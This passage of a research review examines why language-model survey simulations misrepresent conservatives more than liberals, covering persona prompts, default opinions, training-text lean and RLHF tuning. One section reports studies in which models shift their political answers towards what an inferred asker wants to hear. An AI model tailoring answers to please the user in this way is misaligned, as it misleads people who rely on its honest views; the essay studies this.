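The mixture predicts this result if w is large, though the match is loose. Suppose a model scores 0.70 for liberals and 0.60 for conservatives, so its errors are 0.30 and 0.40. If the persona prompt leaves a weight of 0.8 on the default, the errors fall to 0.24 and 0.32, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. If the prompt adds 0.06 to both scores instead, the gap stays at 0.10. If it raises both scores by 10%, the gap grows to 0.11. Santurkar and colleagues write that scores generally improved "by a constant factor", which, read literally, would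 widen the gap rather than shrink it as the mixture predicts. A gap that survives steering also fits other explanations, such as a model having less information about conservatives.

Newer models move much further when given a political label. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 short character descriptions and had them complete the Political Compass Test in character. The test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Without a political label, most characters scored as left-wing and libertarian.

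Adding the words "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions moved the three largest models 4.7 to 5.6 points to the right on the economic axis, while adding "left-libertarian" moved them only 0.9 to 1.8 points to the left. The mixture predicts this asymmetry, because a persona prompt covers a share 1 − w of the distance from the default to the target, and the right-wing target is further away. The larger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these models simulate the right more readily than the left. Since the characters have no human counterparts, the test can't show whether the models stopped short of real right-wing answers or went past them.

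The smaller models' results are harder to explain by any default opinion. Three of the four moved right on economics when the label was "left-libertarian", which a pull towards a left-leaning default would not cause. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, moved further right than it did with the right-wing label.

Distance from the default also doesn't reliably predict which personas are difficult. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the authoritarian left was the hardest persona for models to simulate. They usually gave left-wing economic answers in this role, with an average score of 0.74 for answering in the expected direction, but the score on social questions was 0.48. A libertarian default could explain the difficulty with authoritarian answers, but not why there was less of it with the authoritarian right, which is far from the default on both axes.

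### Debaters that drift towards the default

The evidence so far is correlational, because the researchers observed default opinions and simulations without changing either. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) changed the default opinion in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*.

The researchers created 40 simulated Republicans and 40 simulated Democrats, each with a background story that included views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third kind of debater, the default agent, was told only "You are an American". The debaters took turns speaking, and after each round the researchers asked them to rate how serious the problem they were debating was, from 0 to 10. The debaters couldn't see one another's ratings or their own earlier ones.

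The default agent's opinion hardly changed, and the partisan agents moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The default was closer to the Democrats on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republicans moved the most. Neither side moved past the default's position.

The partisans drifted in the same direction even when the default agent was absent. Two Republicans debating each other became more moderate, as did two Democrats. Agreeableness would not explain this, because agreeable debaters with similar views would have stayed roughly where they were. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this result with an experiment in England, in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

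For the causal test, the researchers had a simulated Republican answer 100 general political questions 20 times each, then trained the underlying model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers. After training, the default agent's final rating of the seriousness of racism fell from 8.4 to between 1.9 and 5.1, depending on how much of the model they allowed to change. The partisan debaters, including the Democrats, also moved to the right, even though they kept their original background stories. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

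This is the best evidence that personas inherit something from the underlying model. But it isn't a clean test of the mixture, because the training may have directly changed how the model simulates a Democrat or a Republican, not just its default. The models are also old and small by current standards.

Debates also differ from surveys. The simulated partisans were far apart before anyone had spoken, and drifted as the conversation grew and the background story became a smaller part of the text. A survey simulation usually asks one question immediately after the persona prompt, so w may be much smaller there. According to *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, interaction between models can also amplify a bias that each has on its own. Simulated partisans could therefore drift strongly in debates even if the pull in surveys is weak.

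### When the asker is a Republican

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that a model's default opinion depends partly on who seems to be asking, not only on the model itself. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adapt their answers to the user's views.

In April 2026, researchers gave six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sets of questions: the Political Compass Test, a political quiz from Pew and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. With no text added to the questions, all six models leaned left on all three sets. On the panel questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 57 to 63 percent of the time. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the figure was 70 to 77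 percent.

They then asked those 500 questions again with one sentence in front, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They gave the model no persona and changed only the description of the asker. In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear. The table shows both results.

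| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats, range across models | Asker wants the Democratic answer, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

A conservative asker moved every model past the midpoint, so that most of its answers were closer to those of Republicans than to those of Democrats. Measured by Wasserstein distance to the asker's own party, a conservative asker moved the models about eight times as far towards Republicans as a progressive asker moved them towards Democrats. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre with a conservative asker, while GPT-4o remained on the left. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed almost nothing.

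Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual test prompt already suggests an asker who prefers left-leaning answers. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. That would explain why describing the asker as progressive changes the models' answers so little. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) similarly found that when ChatGPT had no information about a user, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users.

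Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the main result probably arises partly because models read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer in a conservative way. They give two reasons why this simpler reading can't be the whole explanation. First, the models named the Democratic answer as the wanted one even when they were told nothing about the asker. Second, the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas models committed to left-wing views should have resisted.

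Neither reason is strong. A model that leans towards an answer may also name it as the answer the asker wants, without assuming anything about the asker's politics. The models rated the default asker at 3.9 on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, almost exactly in the middle. If the conservative sentence moved every model to roughly the same position, those that started further left would shift more, whether they were following an instruction or trying to please an audience. That could produce the correlation, which is also imprecise because it is based on only six models.

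The models all lean left, but a single sentence moved their answers closer to those of Republicans, so the default does not prevent conservative answers. It is less clear whether those answers were accurate. On average, the distance from Democrats grew by 0.15, while the distance from Republicans shrank by only 0.08. Some answers may have been more conservative than the typical Republican's, but the difference could also come from comparing single answers with a spread of human opinion.

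### Can a default that moves still act as a fixed pull?

A left-leaning default opinion can cause the gap, as long as it stays constant during the study. Most silicon samples use the same survey wording for every simulated respondent and don't say who is asking. If that wording suggests an academic researcher, it does so for Republican and Democratic personas alike. The default therefore depends on the asker in principle but is constant in practice, and the mixture applies unchanged.

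The default seems fairly steady when the asker's party isn't stated. Törnberg and Schimmel tried describing the asker as an "ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing homework and a retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' average distance from Democrats changed by at most 0.035 for these askers, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. But GPT-5 moved 0.14 away from Democrats for the ordinary American, so its default is less fixed than the other models'.

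However, a persona prompt may also change who appears to be asking. Someone who writes "pretend you are a Republican" presumably wants Republican answers, and a sycophantic model could adjust its default opinion to match, in addition to playing the role. In the earlier example, with Republicans at 3.6 and w at 0.3, suppose sycophancy moves the default from 2.4 to 3.4. The Republican error then falls from 0.36 to 0.06, half the Democratic error. If the default moves to 4.2 instead, simulated Republicans become too conservative by 0.18. A default that shifts with the persona could therefore produce a gap in either direction or no gap, so the hypothesis would no longer predict anything.

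Researchers could test whether a persona overrides the model's sensitivity to who is asking by keeping a Republican persona constant and changing the asker from a progressive Democrat to a conservative Republican. If the simulated Republican's answers changed with the asker, part of what looks like a political default in survey simulations would come from the model's assumption about who is asking.

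### Is the default a liberal persona?

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, examined the models' internal states instead of their answers. If the default is in effect a mild liberal persona, a model's internal state without a persona should be closer to its state with a liberal persona than to its state with a conservative one.

Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its internal state for 9,493 common words and measured how far each word leaned towards "liberal" or "conservative" and towards "good" or "bad". Words that leaned liberal also tended to lean good when the model had a liberal persona (correlation 0.75), and words that leaned conservative tended to lean good when it had a conservative persona (0.79). With no persona, the correlation was 0.02.

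By this measure, the model without a persona is halfway between the liberal and conservative personas, not mildly liberal. The conservative persona also linked "conservative" with "good" slightly more strongly than the liberal persona linked "liberal" with "good". That link should have been weaker if the conservative persona were a liberal default with some conservatism mixed in.

The model's judgements about particular statements gave a different result. Kozlowski and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, to detect from the model's internal state whether it represented a claim as true or an action as morally acceptable. They trained the probes only on uncontroversial examples, with no persona given to the model, and then applied them to claims and actions that divide liberals and conservatives.

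For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median probability one probe assigned to the claim being true was 86 percent with no persona, 98 percent with the liberal persona, and well below 50 percent with the conservative persona. Here the default was much nearer the liberal persona. The model's behaviour was consistent with the probes. Without a persona, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones.

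Some of this lean on factual claims isn't political, because one of the conservative claims was that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, which a good truth probe should reject. The moral judgements avoid this problem, and the probes still rated nearly all the liberal positions acceptable without any persona. So the default resembles the liberal persona in its judgements on disputed issues, even though it has no general association between "liberal" and "good". Surveys ask for judgements of that kind, so the probe results are more relevant here than the lack of a general association.

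The model kept some of its default judgements when it took on the conservative persona. It rarely denied the reality of climate change, and the probes still classified many conservative claims as untrue. A real sample of conservatives would include people who accept those claims, so a simulation that leaves them out would be too moderate. This is the error expected from the mixture, but it may be limited to questions on which the model has learned that one answer is false. The model did adopt conservative moral positions under the same persona, with the probes' median ratings of conservative actions between 67 and 97 percent acceptable.

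### Too much persona instead of too little

The mixture assumes that a persona has too little influence on the answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured that influence in *Answering the persona, not the person* and found that it was too strong. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona included the participant's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each persona, on subjects such as immigration, redistribution and trust.

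Suchecki and Florès calculated how much of the variation in answers they could predict from the persona, relative to the total variation among real people. The figure was 0.192 for real people, 0.617 for those simulated with Gemini, and 0.468 for those simulated with GPT-5-mini. The models gave each persona something close to its typical answer, even though real people with the same circumstances and values disagree a good deal.

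A default that diluted the persona would have had the opposite effect. It would multiply every difference between personas by 1 − w, and so multiply the predictable variation by (1 − w)². If w were 0.3, the predictable variation should have fallen from 0.192 to about 0.094. The observed figures are five to seven times as high. The personas did not mention party or ideology, so the result may not apply exactly to simulated Republicans. But it agrees with the excessive distance between the parties that Bang and colleagues found in American surveys.

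Suchecki and Florès's account includes something like a default, because each model also shifts all its answers by its own constant amount, whatever the persona. Huang and Lee's two models that erred in opposite directions on vaccine safety would fit this description. Unlike a mixture, a constant shift adds the same error to both parties, so by itself it produces no partisan gap. With a leftward shift, simulated Republicans could be less accurate than simulated Democrats because they are too conservative only if the model exaggerated Republicans' views more than Democrats', by over twice the size of the shift.

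## Does the training text cause the gap?

A model learns both its default opinion and its picture of conservatives mainly from its training text. If that text is a poor record of conservative opinion, simulated conservatives will be inaccurate even when a persona prompt fully replaces the model's default opinion. This explanation usually combines three claims: that the text contains less conservative writing than liberal writing, that outsiders wrote much of the text about conservatives, and that the text is out of date. Each could be true without the others, and they predict different errors.

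### What each claim predicts

A shortage of conservative writing in the training text affects how often a model gives conservative answers when it has no persona. The shortage matters less when the model is given a conservative persona, because the model then only needs to have learned from enough conservative text, regardless of how much liberal text there was.

Suppose a model estimated a group's support for a policy by counting n independent documents. If half the group supports the policy, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.25/n). With 100 conservative documents and 177 liberal ones, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for conservatives and 3.8 for liberals. With a thousand times as many of each, it is 0.16 and 0.12 points. A shortage of conservative text should therefore cause a gap in accuracy on obscure questions and almost none on widely debated ones. The errors would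 have no consistent direction unless the model replaces missing information with a left-leaning default, which would usually make simulated conservatives too moderate.

Authorship does predict a direction. Suppose outsiders wrote a share a of the text about conservatives and place the average conservative at O, while real conservatives are at H. A model that averages all the text will place conservatives at (1 − a)H + aO, so

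signed error = a(O − H).

If real conservatives average 4.0 on a five-point scale, but outsiders imagine an average of 4.6 and write half the text about conservatives, the simulated average is 4.3. The simulated average is then wrong in the same direction as the outsiders' estimate, but by half as much. This causes a partisan gap if outsiders write a larger share of the text about conservatives than of the text about liberals, or if they are more wrong about conservatives.

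Training on old text makes a model simulate a group's past opinions rather than its current ones. If conservatives have moved right on an issue since the text was written, simulated conservatives will be too moderate, and if they have moved left, simulated conservatives will be too extreme. The direction of the error should therefore vary between issues, and simulated conservatives should be less accurate than simulated liberals only on issues where conservative opinion has changed more than liberal opinion.

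### How much of the text leans left

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested the first claim. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose training text is public and doesn't overlap. They analysed a random sample of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of four pretraining collections, leaving out code and mathematics. They also analysed two collections that Olmo 3's developers used for alignment tuning, one of demonstrations and one of preferences between replies. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

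| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, demonstrations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

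The true imbalance may be larger. When Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling on news articles that people had already rated, it correctly labelled 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the rest neutral.

Mistakes about neutral documents are harder to allow for. In the same test, the classifier labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as left or right. The rate should be much lower for web pages, since most have less to do with politics than news articles do. But more than nine in ten documents are neutral, so even a low error rate could noticeably inflate the political share. If the classifier mislabelled 1 percent of the neutral pages in Dolma 3, those pages would account for about 0.9 of the 6.0 percentage points it labelled as political.

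Ceron and colleagues also checked the sources of news in three of the collections. Among documents from 94 popular American news outlets, 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) counted as left-leaning, so this is weaker support than it seems.

The imbalance in pretraining text is probably real, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't leave a model short of conservative writing. Dolma 3 contains 4.05 terabytes of text. If only 1 percent of that leaned right, it would still be about 40 gigabytes, or tens of thousands of books. Shor and colleagues found the partisan gap on national policy questions, where a shortage should matter least because people discuss them so much.

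The imbalance also varies by issue. The published counts imply that 23 percent of the documents in The Pile that took a side on environmental protection opposed more of it, while 46 percent of those that took a side on immigration supported restricting it. This fits the default opinions that Aldahoul and colleagues measured, which were further left on climate than on immigration. If the proportions also affected personas, models should simulate conservatives considerably less accurately on the environment than on immigration.

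Ceron and colleagues then compared the stance of the training text with each model's own stance on eight policy issues. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting guides, asking about each statement 2,160 times in varied wording. The correlation between the text's stance and the model's averaged 0.88.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's stances would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that it does not establish a cause. The correlation also concerns only the models' default opinions, since they were not given personas.

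### How well models predict each party's language

If models had too little conservative text to learn from, they should be bad at predicting what conservatives write. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text t of L tokens,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t)).

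A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Lerner and Yvon tested five base models and their tuned versions on party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, in 37 languages altogether.

For ten of the languages, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted the parties' manifestos, using a related measure that adjusts for text length in characters. The worst-predicted family got 0 points and the best got 4, so a model that favoured no family would give each an average of about 2.

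| Party family | Average points, range across ten models |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Conservative parties scored above 2 in all ten models, and higher than both the liberals and the socialist left. Scores below 2 would be expected if models were generally worse at predicting the right, but only the nationalists fit that pattern.

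In the European Parliament results, perplexity doesn't rise or fall steadily from left to right either. For the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, it was 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right group. It was higher for the Greens, at 21.0, and for the European Conservatives and Reformists, at 21.6, but only 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a right-wing Eurosceptic group. The base and tuned versions gave very similar results, so Lerner and Yvon attribute the differences to pretraining.

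What this implies for simulated Republicans depends partly on whether real Republicans' language is closer to that of European conservatives or European nationalists. Lerner and Yvon used politicians' formal texts, and ordinary voters write differently. Unusual vocabulary can also make a party's texts hard to predict, even if the training text includes plenty of them.

A closer test would put a party label before American voters' writing and measure how much the label improves the model's predictions of the text. If "Republican" helped less than "Democrat", the model would have learned less about what distinguishes Republicans, and persona prompts rely on that knowledge.

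### Who writes about conservatives

People seldom mention their own race or disability when they write about something else, so a phrase such as "a blind person" may have been written online by someone who can see. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models told to answer as a member of a group instead answer the way outsiders portray that group.

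The researchers studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, with 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others, who were outsiders, answered as they imagined a member would. Four language models answered the same questions when prompted to take on the identity. The researchers used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

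One question was what it is like to have the identity in American society. Answers from simulated white people were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, those from simulated people with impaired vision in 18, and those from simulated non-binary people in 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders are more likely than members to mention these identities. White people rarely remark on being white, while others often discuss people with impaired vision.

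The pattern was weaker on political questions. Simulated people with impaired vision were closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons, and simulated white people were closer in only 15. One simulated person with impaired vision began an opinion on immigration by saying that they might not be able to see the border.

Replacing the label with a name partly corrected the problem for some groups. Answers generated for names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, were often closer to those of real Black participants than answers generated for the label "Black man". This supports the authorship explanation, because names appear with people's own writing more often than racial labels do.

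Wang and colleagues did not run this test on any political group. They used liberal, moderate and conservative personas only to see whether political labels made a model's answers more varied. The test's result may not apply to political groups, because people who write about politics often say which side they are on. For example, a social media profile that includes the word "conservative" links that label to its author's own posts.

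The closest test for parties is in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about green consumption, then asked them to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. They also asked the chatbots playing a typical Democrat and a typical Republican the same questions. The table shows the size of each error in standard deviations.

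| Party described | Opponents' guess | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| Democrats | 0.24 | 0.56 |

A general tendency to exaggerate both parties explains the chatbots' errors about the environment better than the authorship formula does. Democrats underestimated how much Republicans care about the environment, and so did the Republican chatbot, by a smaller amount. Taken alone, this fits the formula, with outsiders' writing making up 41 percent of the text about Republicans (the chatbot's error divided by the Democrats' error, or 0.61/1.49). But the same calculation for text about Democrats gives 233 percent (0.56/0.24), which is impossible. Democrats were about six times as wrong about Republicans as Republicans were about Democrats, while the two chatbots were almost equally wrong.

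The calculation isn't conclusive, because people who write about the other party online may have stronger stereotypes than survey participants do. The study also covers only one topic. But the moral questionnaires gave a similar result, since most of the models tested did not reproduce people's belief that conservatives care little about harm and fairness.

What non-conservatives write about conservatives could help models with a different task, simulating what Democrats believe about Republicans. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) studies this misperception, among others.

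### A model that had never heard of COVID-19

In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) asked the original GPT-3, whose training text ends in October 2019, before the pandemic, for liberal and conservative opinions on COVID-19. Each prompt began with a strong partisan statement, such as "I am a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican", and included the simulated person's 2016 vote. It then mentioned a controversy over the new virus and ended with an unfinished sentence about one of 49 issues for the model to complete.

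The researchers wrote 179 versions of these questions and collected 500 completions of each for each side, 179,000 in all. They scored every completion by whether its meaning was closer to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea". In 84 percent of cases, the liberal and conservative completions differed in the same direction as liberals' and conservatives' answers in 2020 surveys.

This was hard to predict because, as Kozlowski and colleagues point out, psychologists associate conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Even so, GPT-3's simulated liberals were more willing than its simulated conservatives to wear masks and get vaccinated. On 37 questions about older issues such as abortion and gun control, most wordings gave the correct direction for 35, or 95 percent. The difference between 95 and 84 percent roughly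 indicates how much accuracy the model lost by having no text about the newer subject, though the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

The study can't show which side GPT-3 simulated less accurately, because the score records only the direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives. Suppose 80 percent of real liberals and 30 percent of real conservatives support a mandate. Simulated figures of 60 and 55 percent would count as correct, although the conservative figure is off by 25 points and the liberal one by 20.

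The simulation's errors don't show whether the training text causes the gap either. Simulated conservatives were more likely than simulated liberals to favour requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars and restaurants, and to say that people should fear the virus. Either result could mean that the simulated conservatives were too cautious, that the simulated liberals were not cautious enough, or both.

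The reasons GPT-3 generated for its answers about fear suggest errors in simulating both conservatives and liberals. Simulated conservatives who feared the virus often described it as a foreign weapon, while simulated liberals who were unworried often said they trusted the government and scientists to deal with it. Among real liberals in 2020, trust in scientists went along with fear of the virus, but GPT-3 gave that trust as a reason not to be afraid.

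The study is therefore good evidence that a model trained on old text can predict the direction of a partisan difference, even on a new subject. It doesn't show whether old text makes the predicted size of the difference less accurate, or whether any such loss of accuracy is greater for conservatives.

### Changing the text

Experiments that change a model's training text provide better evidence of cause than comparisons between existing models. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on additional text. They used six collections of similar size, containing left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and Reddit. Then they gave the models the Political Compass Test.

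Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The most striking change came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved it from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Most other changes were small, and training RoBERTa for longer or on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

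Feng and colleagues also split the collections at January 20, 2017, when Donald Trump first became president. In most cases, the later text moved models further from the centre than the earlier text did. If training text affects simulated personas in the same way, old text should make simulated partisans too moderate. Bang and colleagues found the opposite error in recent models, which placed the parties too far apart, so old text can't be the main problem in those models.

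A year earlier, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2 for each party. They identified partisans on Twitter by the politicians each user followed, and collected those users' tweets from January 2019 to April 2020. Democrats had written about 1.6 times as many tweets as Republicans, so the researchers discarded some at random until each party had 4.76 million. This design addresses two of the claims, because the parties had equal amounts of text and each party's own supporters wrote it.

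They then had each model complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times and used a classifier to rate the completions as positive, neutral or negative. From these ratings, they predicted which party felt warmer towards each of 30 people and groups in an ANES survey. The predictions were right 97 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a version of GPT-3 that received only a party label.

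That difference is about one item out of 30. Averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned each name also reached 93 percent. More than 60 percent of the tweets each model generated appeared in its training data, so the method worked partly by repeating what people had already written. Jiang and colleagues' test records only which party was warmer towards each item, so it can't show whether balanced text removes the partisan accuracy gap.

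Both experiments used models that are far out of date, and later work has mostly taken other approaches. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes extending the CommunityLM method to states and congressional districts. Other studies have trained models on answers instead of partisan writing. Suh and colleagues used survey results, and Taubenfeld and colleagues used a simulated partisan's replies. These experiments show that a model's opinions are easy to change after pretraining, but they don't show how the pretraining text shaped those opinions.

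To test that, researchers could train otherwise identical models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They could vary the amount of conservative writing in one comparison and the share written by conservatives themselves in another, then measure the signed error for both parties. Ceron and colleagues also suggest studying the effect of modifying training text in future work.

### The gap in base models

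The strongest evidence that training text contributes to the gap is that Suh and colleagues found a gap in Llama-3-70B, a base model with no alignment tuning. Tuning could still have had an indirect effect, since web text collected after 2022 may include replies written by tuned chatbots. The finding also comes from only one model, and the choice of questions may account for part of that model's gap.

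The main objection comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who found that the default answers of early base models were not closest to those of liberals. If left-leaning text caused the gap by giving models a left-leaning default, these models should have leaned left too. Similarly, Pythia had the most left-heavy pretraining text of the models that Ceron and colleagues studied, yet it was the only one to lean slightly towards restricting immigration, and its stances correlated most weakly with its training text.

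But base models often fail to follow the format of a survey question, and Pythia gave many invalid answers. A model that answers almost at random will seem moderate whatever opinions its training text contains. The early results are therefore weak evidence that the text was balanced, but they show that left-heavy text doesn't automatically produce left-leaning survey answers.

The two findings are compatible if the gap in base models comes from what the models learned about each party, not from their default opinions. Llama-3-70B could have learned a less accurate picture of Republicans than of Democrats even if its answers without a persona were in the middle. Pretraining text can therefore probably cause some of the gap without alignment tuning, but the larger amount of left-leaning text is not enough to explain it.

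## Does alignment tuning cause the gap?

The partisan accuracy gap also appears in base models, which have had no alignment tuning. Llama-3-70B had one, and *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* tested five other base models and found larger errors for Republican personas than for Democratic ones in most settings. Tuning therefore can't be the only cause of the gap, but it could widen it.

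### How tuning could act

Raters and developers may prefer liberal answers, in which case tuning would move a model's opinions to the left. Tuning also trains a model towards the best-rated replies instead of the full range of what people write, which could make its answers too uniform. Safety training discourages statements that developers consider harmful or false but that some real respondents would endorse.

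One formula covers all of these effects. In the standard theory of RLHF, training raises the reward that a model's answers earn, but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For two possible answers, the ideal result is

tuned odds = base odds × e^(d/β),

where d is the difference in reward between the answers and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 70 percent of real conservatives give the conservative answer to a question, 70 percent of real liberals give the liberal one, and a base model reproduces both figures. If the liberal answer earns a slightly higher reward, with d equal to β, then after tuning only 46 percent of simulated conservatives give the conservative answer, while 86 percent of simulated liberals give the liberal one. Both simulated groups move left, but the error is 24 points for conservatives and 16 for liberals.

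If the answer more typical of the persona gets the higher reward, both shares rise to 86 percent. Both groups are then too uniform, but there is no gap unless one party is more divided than the other.

Safety training would correspond to a large d against one answer. With d at four times β, the probability of the conservative answer falls from 70 percent to 4 percent. This would make simulated conservatives much too moderate, but only on questions where real conservatives often give an answer that developers discourage.

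Tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, including an instruction to answer as a Republican, so it should reduce the error in simulating members of both parties. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models better at predicting how individuals answered political questions.

### Default opinions before and after tuning

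The best-known evidence that tuning causes the gap comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who compared the answers models gave without a persona to those of five ideological groups. The table shows how closely six of their nine models matched each group, where 1 is a perfect match. The first four are from OpenAI and the last two from AI21 Labs.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta |
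|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal people about equally well. The tuned text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well. Its score was 0.111 lower than davinci's for very conservative people and 0.057 lower for very liberal people, so about half of the drop for very conservative people was common to both groups.

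That shared loss probably comes from a narrower range of answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 0.99. Its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the range of views within those groups. For example, its answers implied that over 99 percent of people approved of Joe Biden.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resemble the raters OpenAI described for an earlier tuned model. Those raters were mostly young, with almost nobody over 65, and many had college degrees. However, OpenAI may have used different raters for its commercial models, so the resemblance doesn't show that raters caused the shift. AI21's tuned model shifted much less, so tuning doesn't always have a large political effect.

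The models answered without being given a persona, so these scores don't measure how well they simulate respondents. The models are also several generations old, and their developers published too little to establish that davinci and text-davinci-003 differ only in their tuning.

Aldahoul and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with newer models, giving questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 2022 scale, where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans +4.2, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the centre and base Llama scored −1.73. All three tuned versions scored about −2.75. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. It also moved all three left on the 2024 questions.

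Some base models give answers that don't depend on the question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Aldahoul and colleagues checked for this problem by reversing the order of the options. Three base models kept the same answer on more than 85 percent of questions, and the researchers excluded a fourth that always chose whichever option came first. The three models' moderate positions are therefore probably real, and the left-leaning defaults of their tuned versions more likely come from tuning than from pretraining.

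A large shift in default opinion can leave the partisan accuracy gap almost unchanged, because in the mixture described earlier the shift's effect depends on w, the share of the default that remains in a persona's answers. A default of 0 is 1.2 points further from strong Republicans than from strong Democrats, while a default of −2.75 is 6.7 points further. With w at 0.3, a base model with a default of 0 would have a gap of 0.36 points. A tuned model with a default of −2.75 would have a gap of 2.0 points if w stayed the same, but only 0.34 if better instruction-following reduced w to 0.05.

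### What reward models score highly

Collecting human ratings for every reply during RLHF would be too slow, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each reply a score, r, and developers fit the scores to pairs of replies that people have compared, using

P(people prefer reply 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The difference between two scores is the d in the earlier formula, so a political lean in the scores can change a model's opinions.

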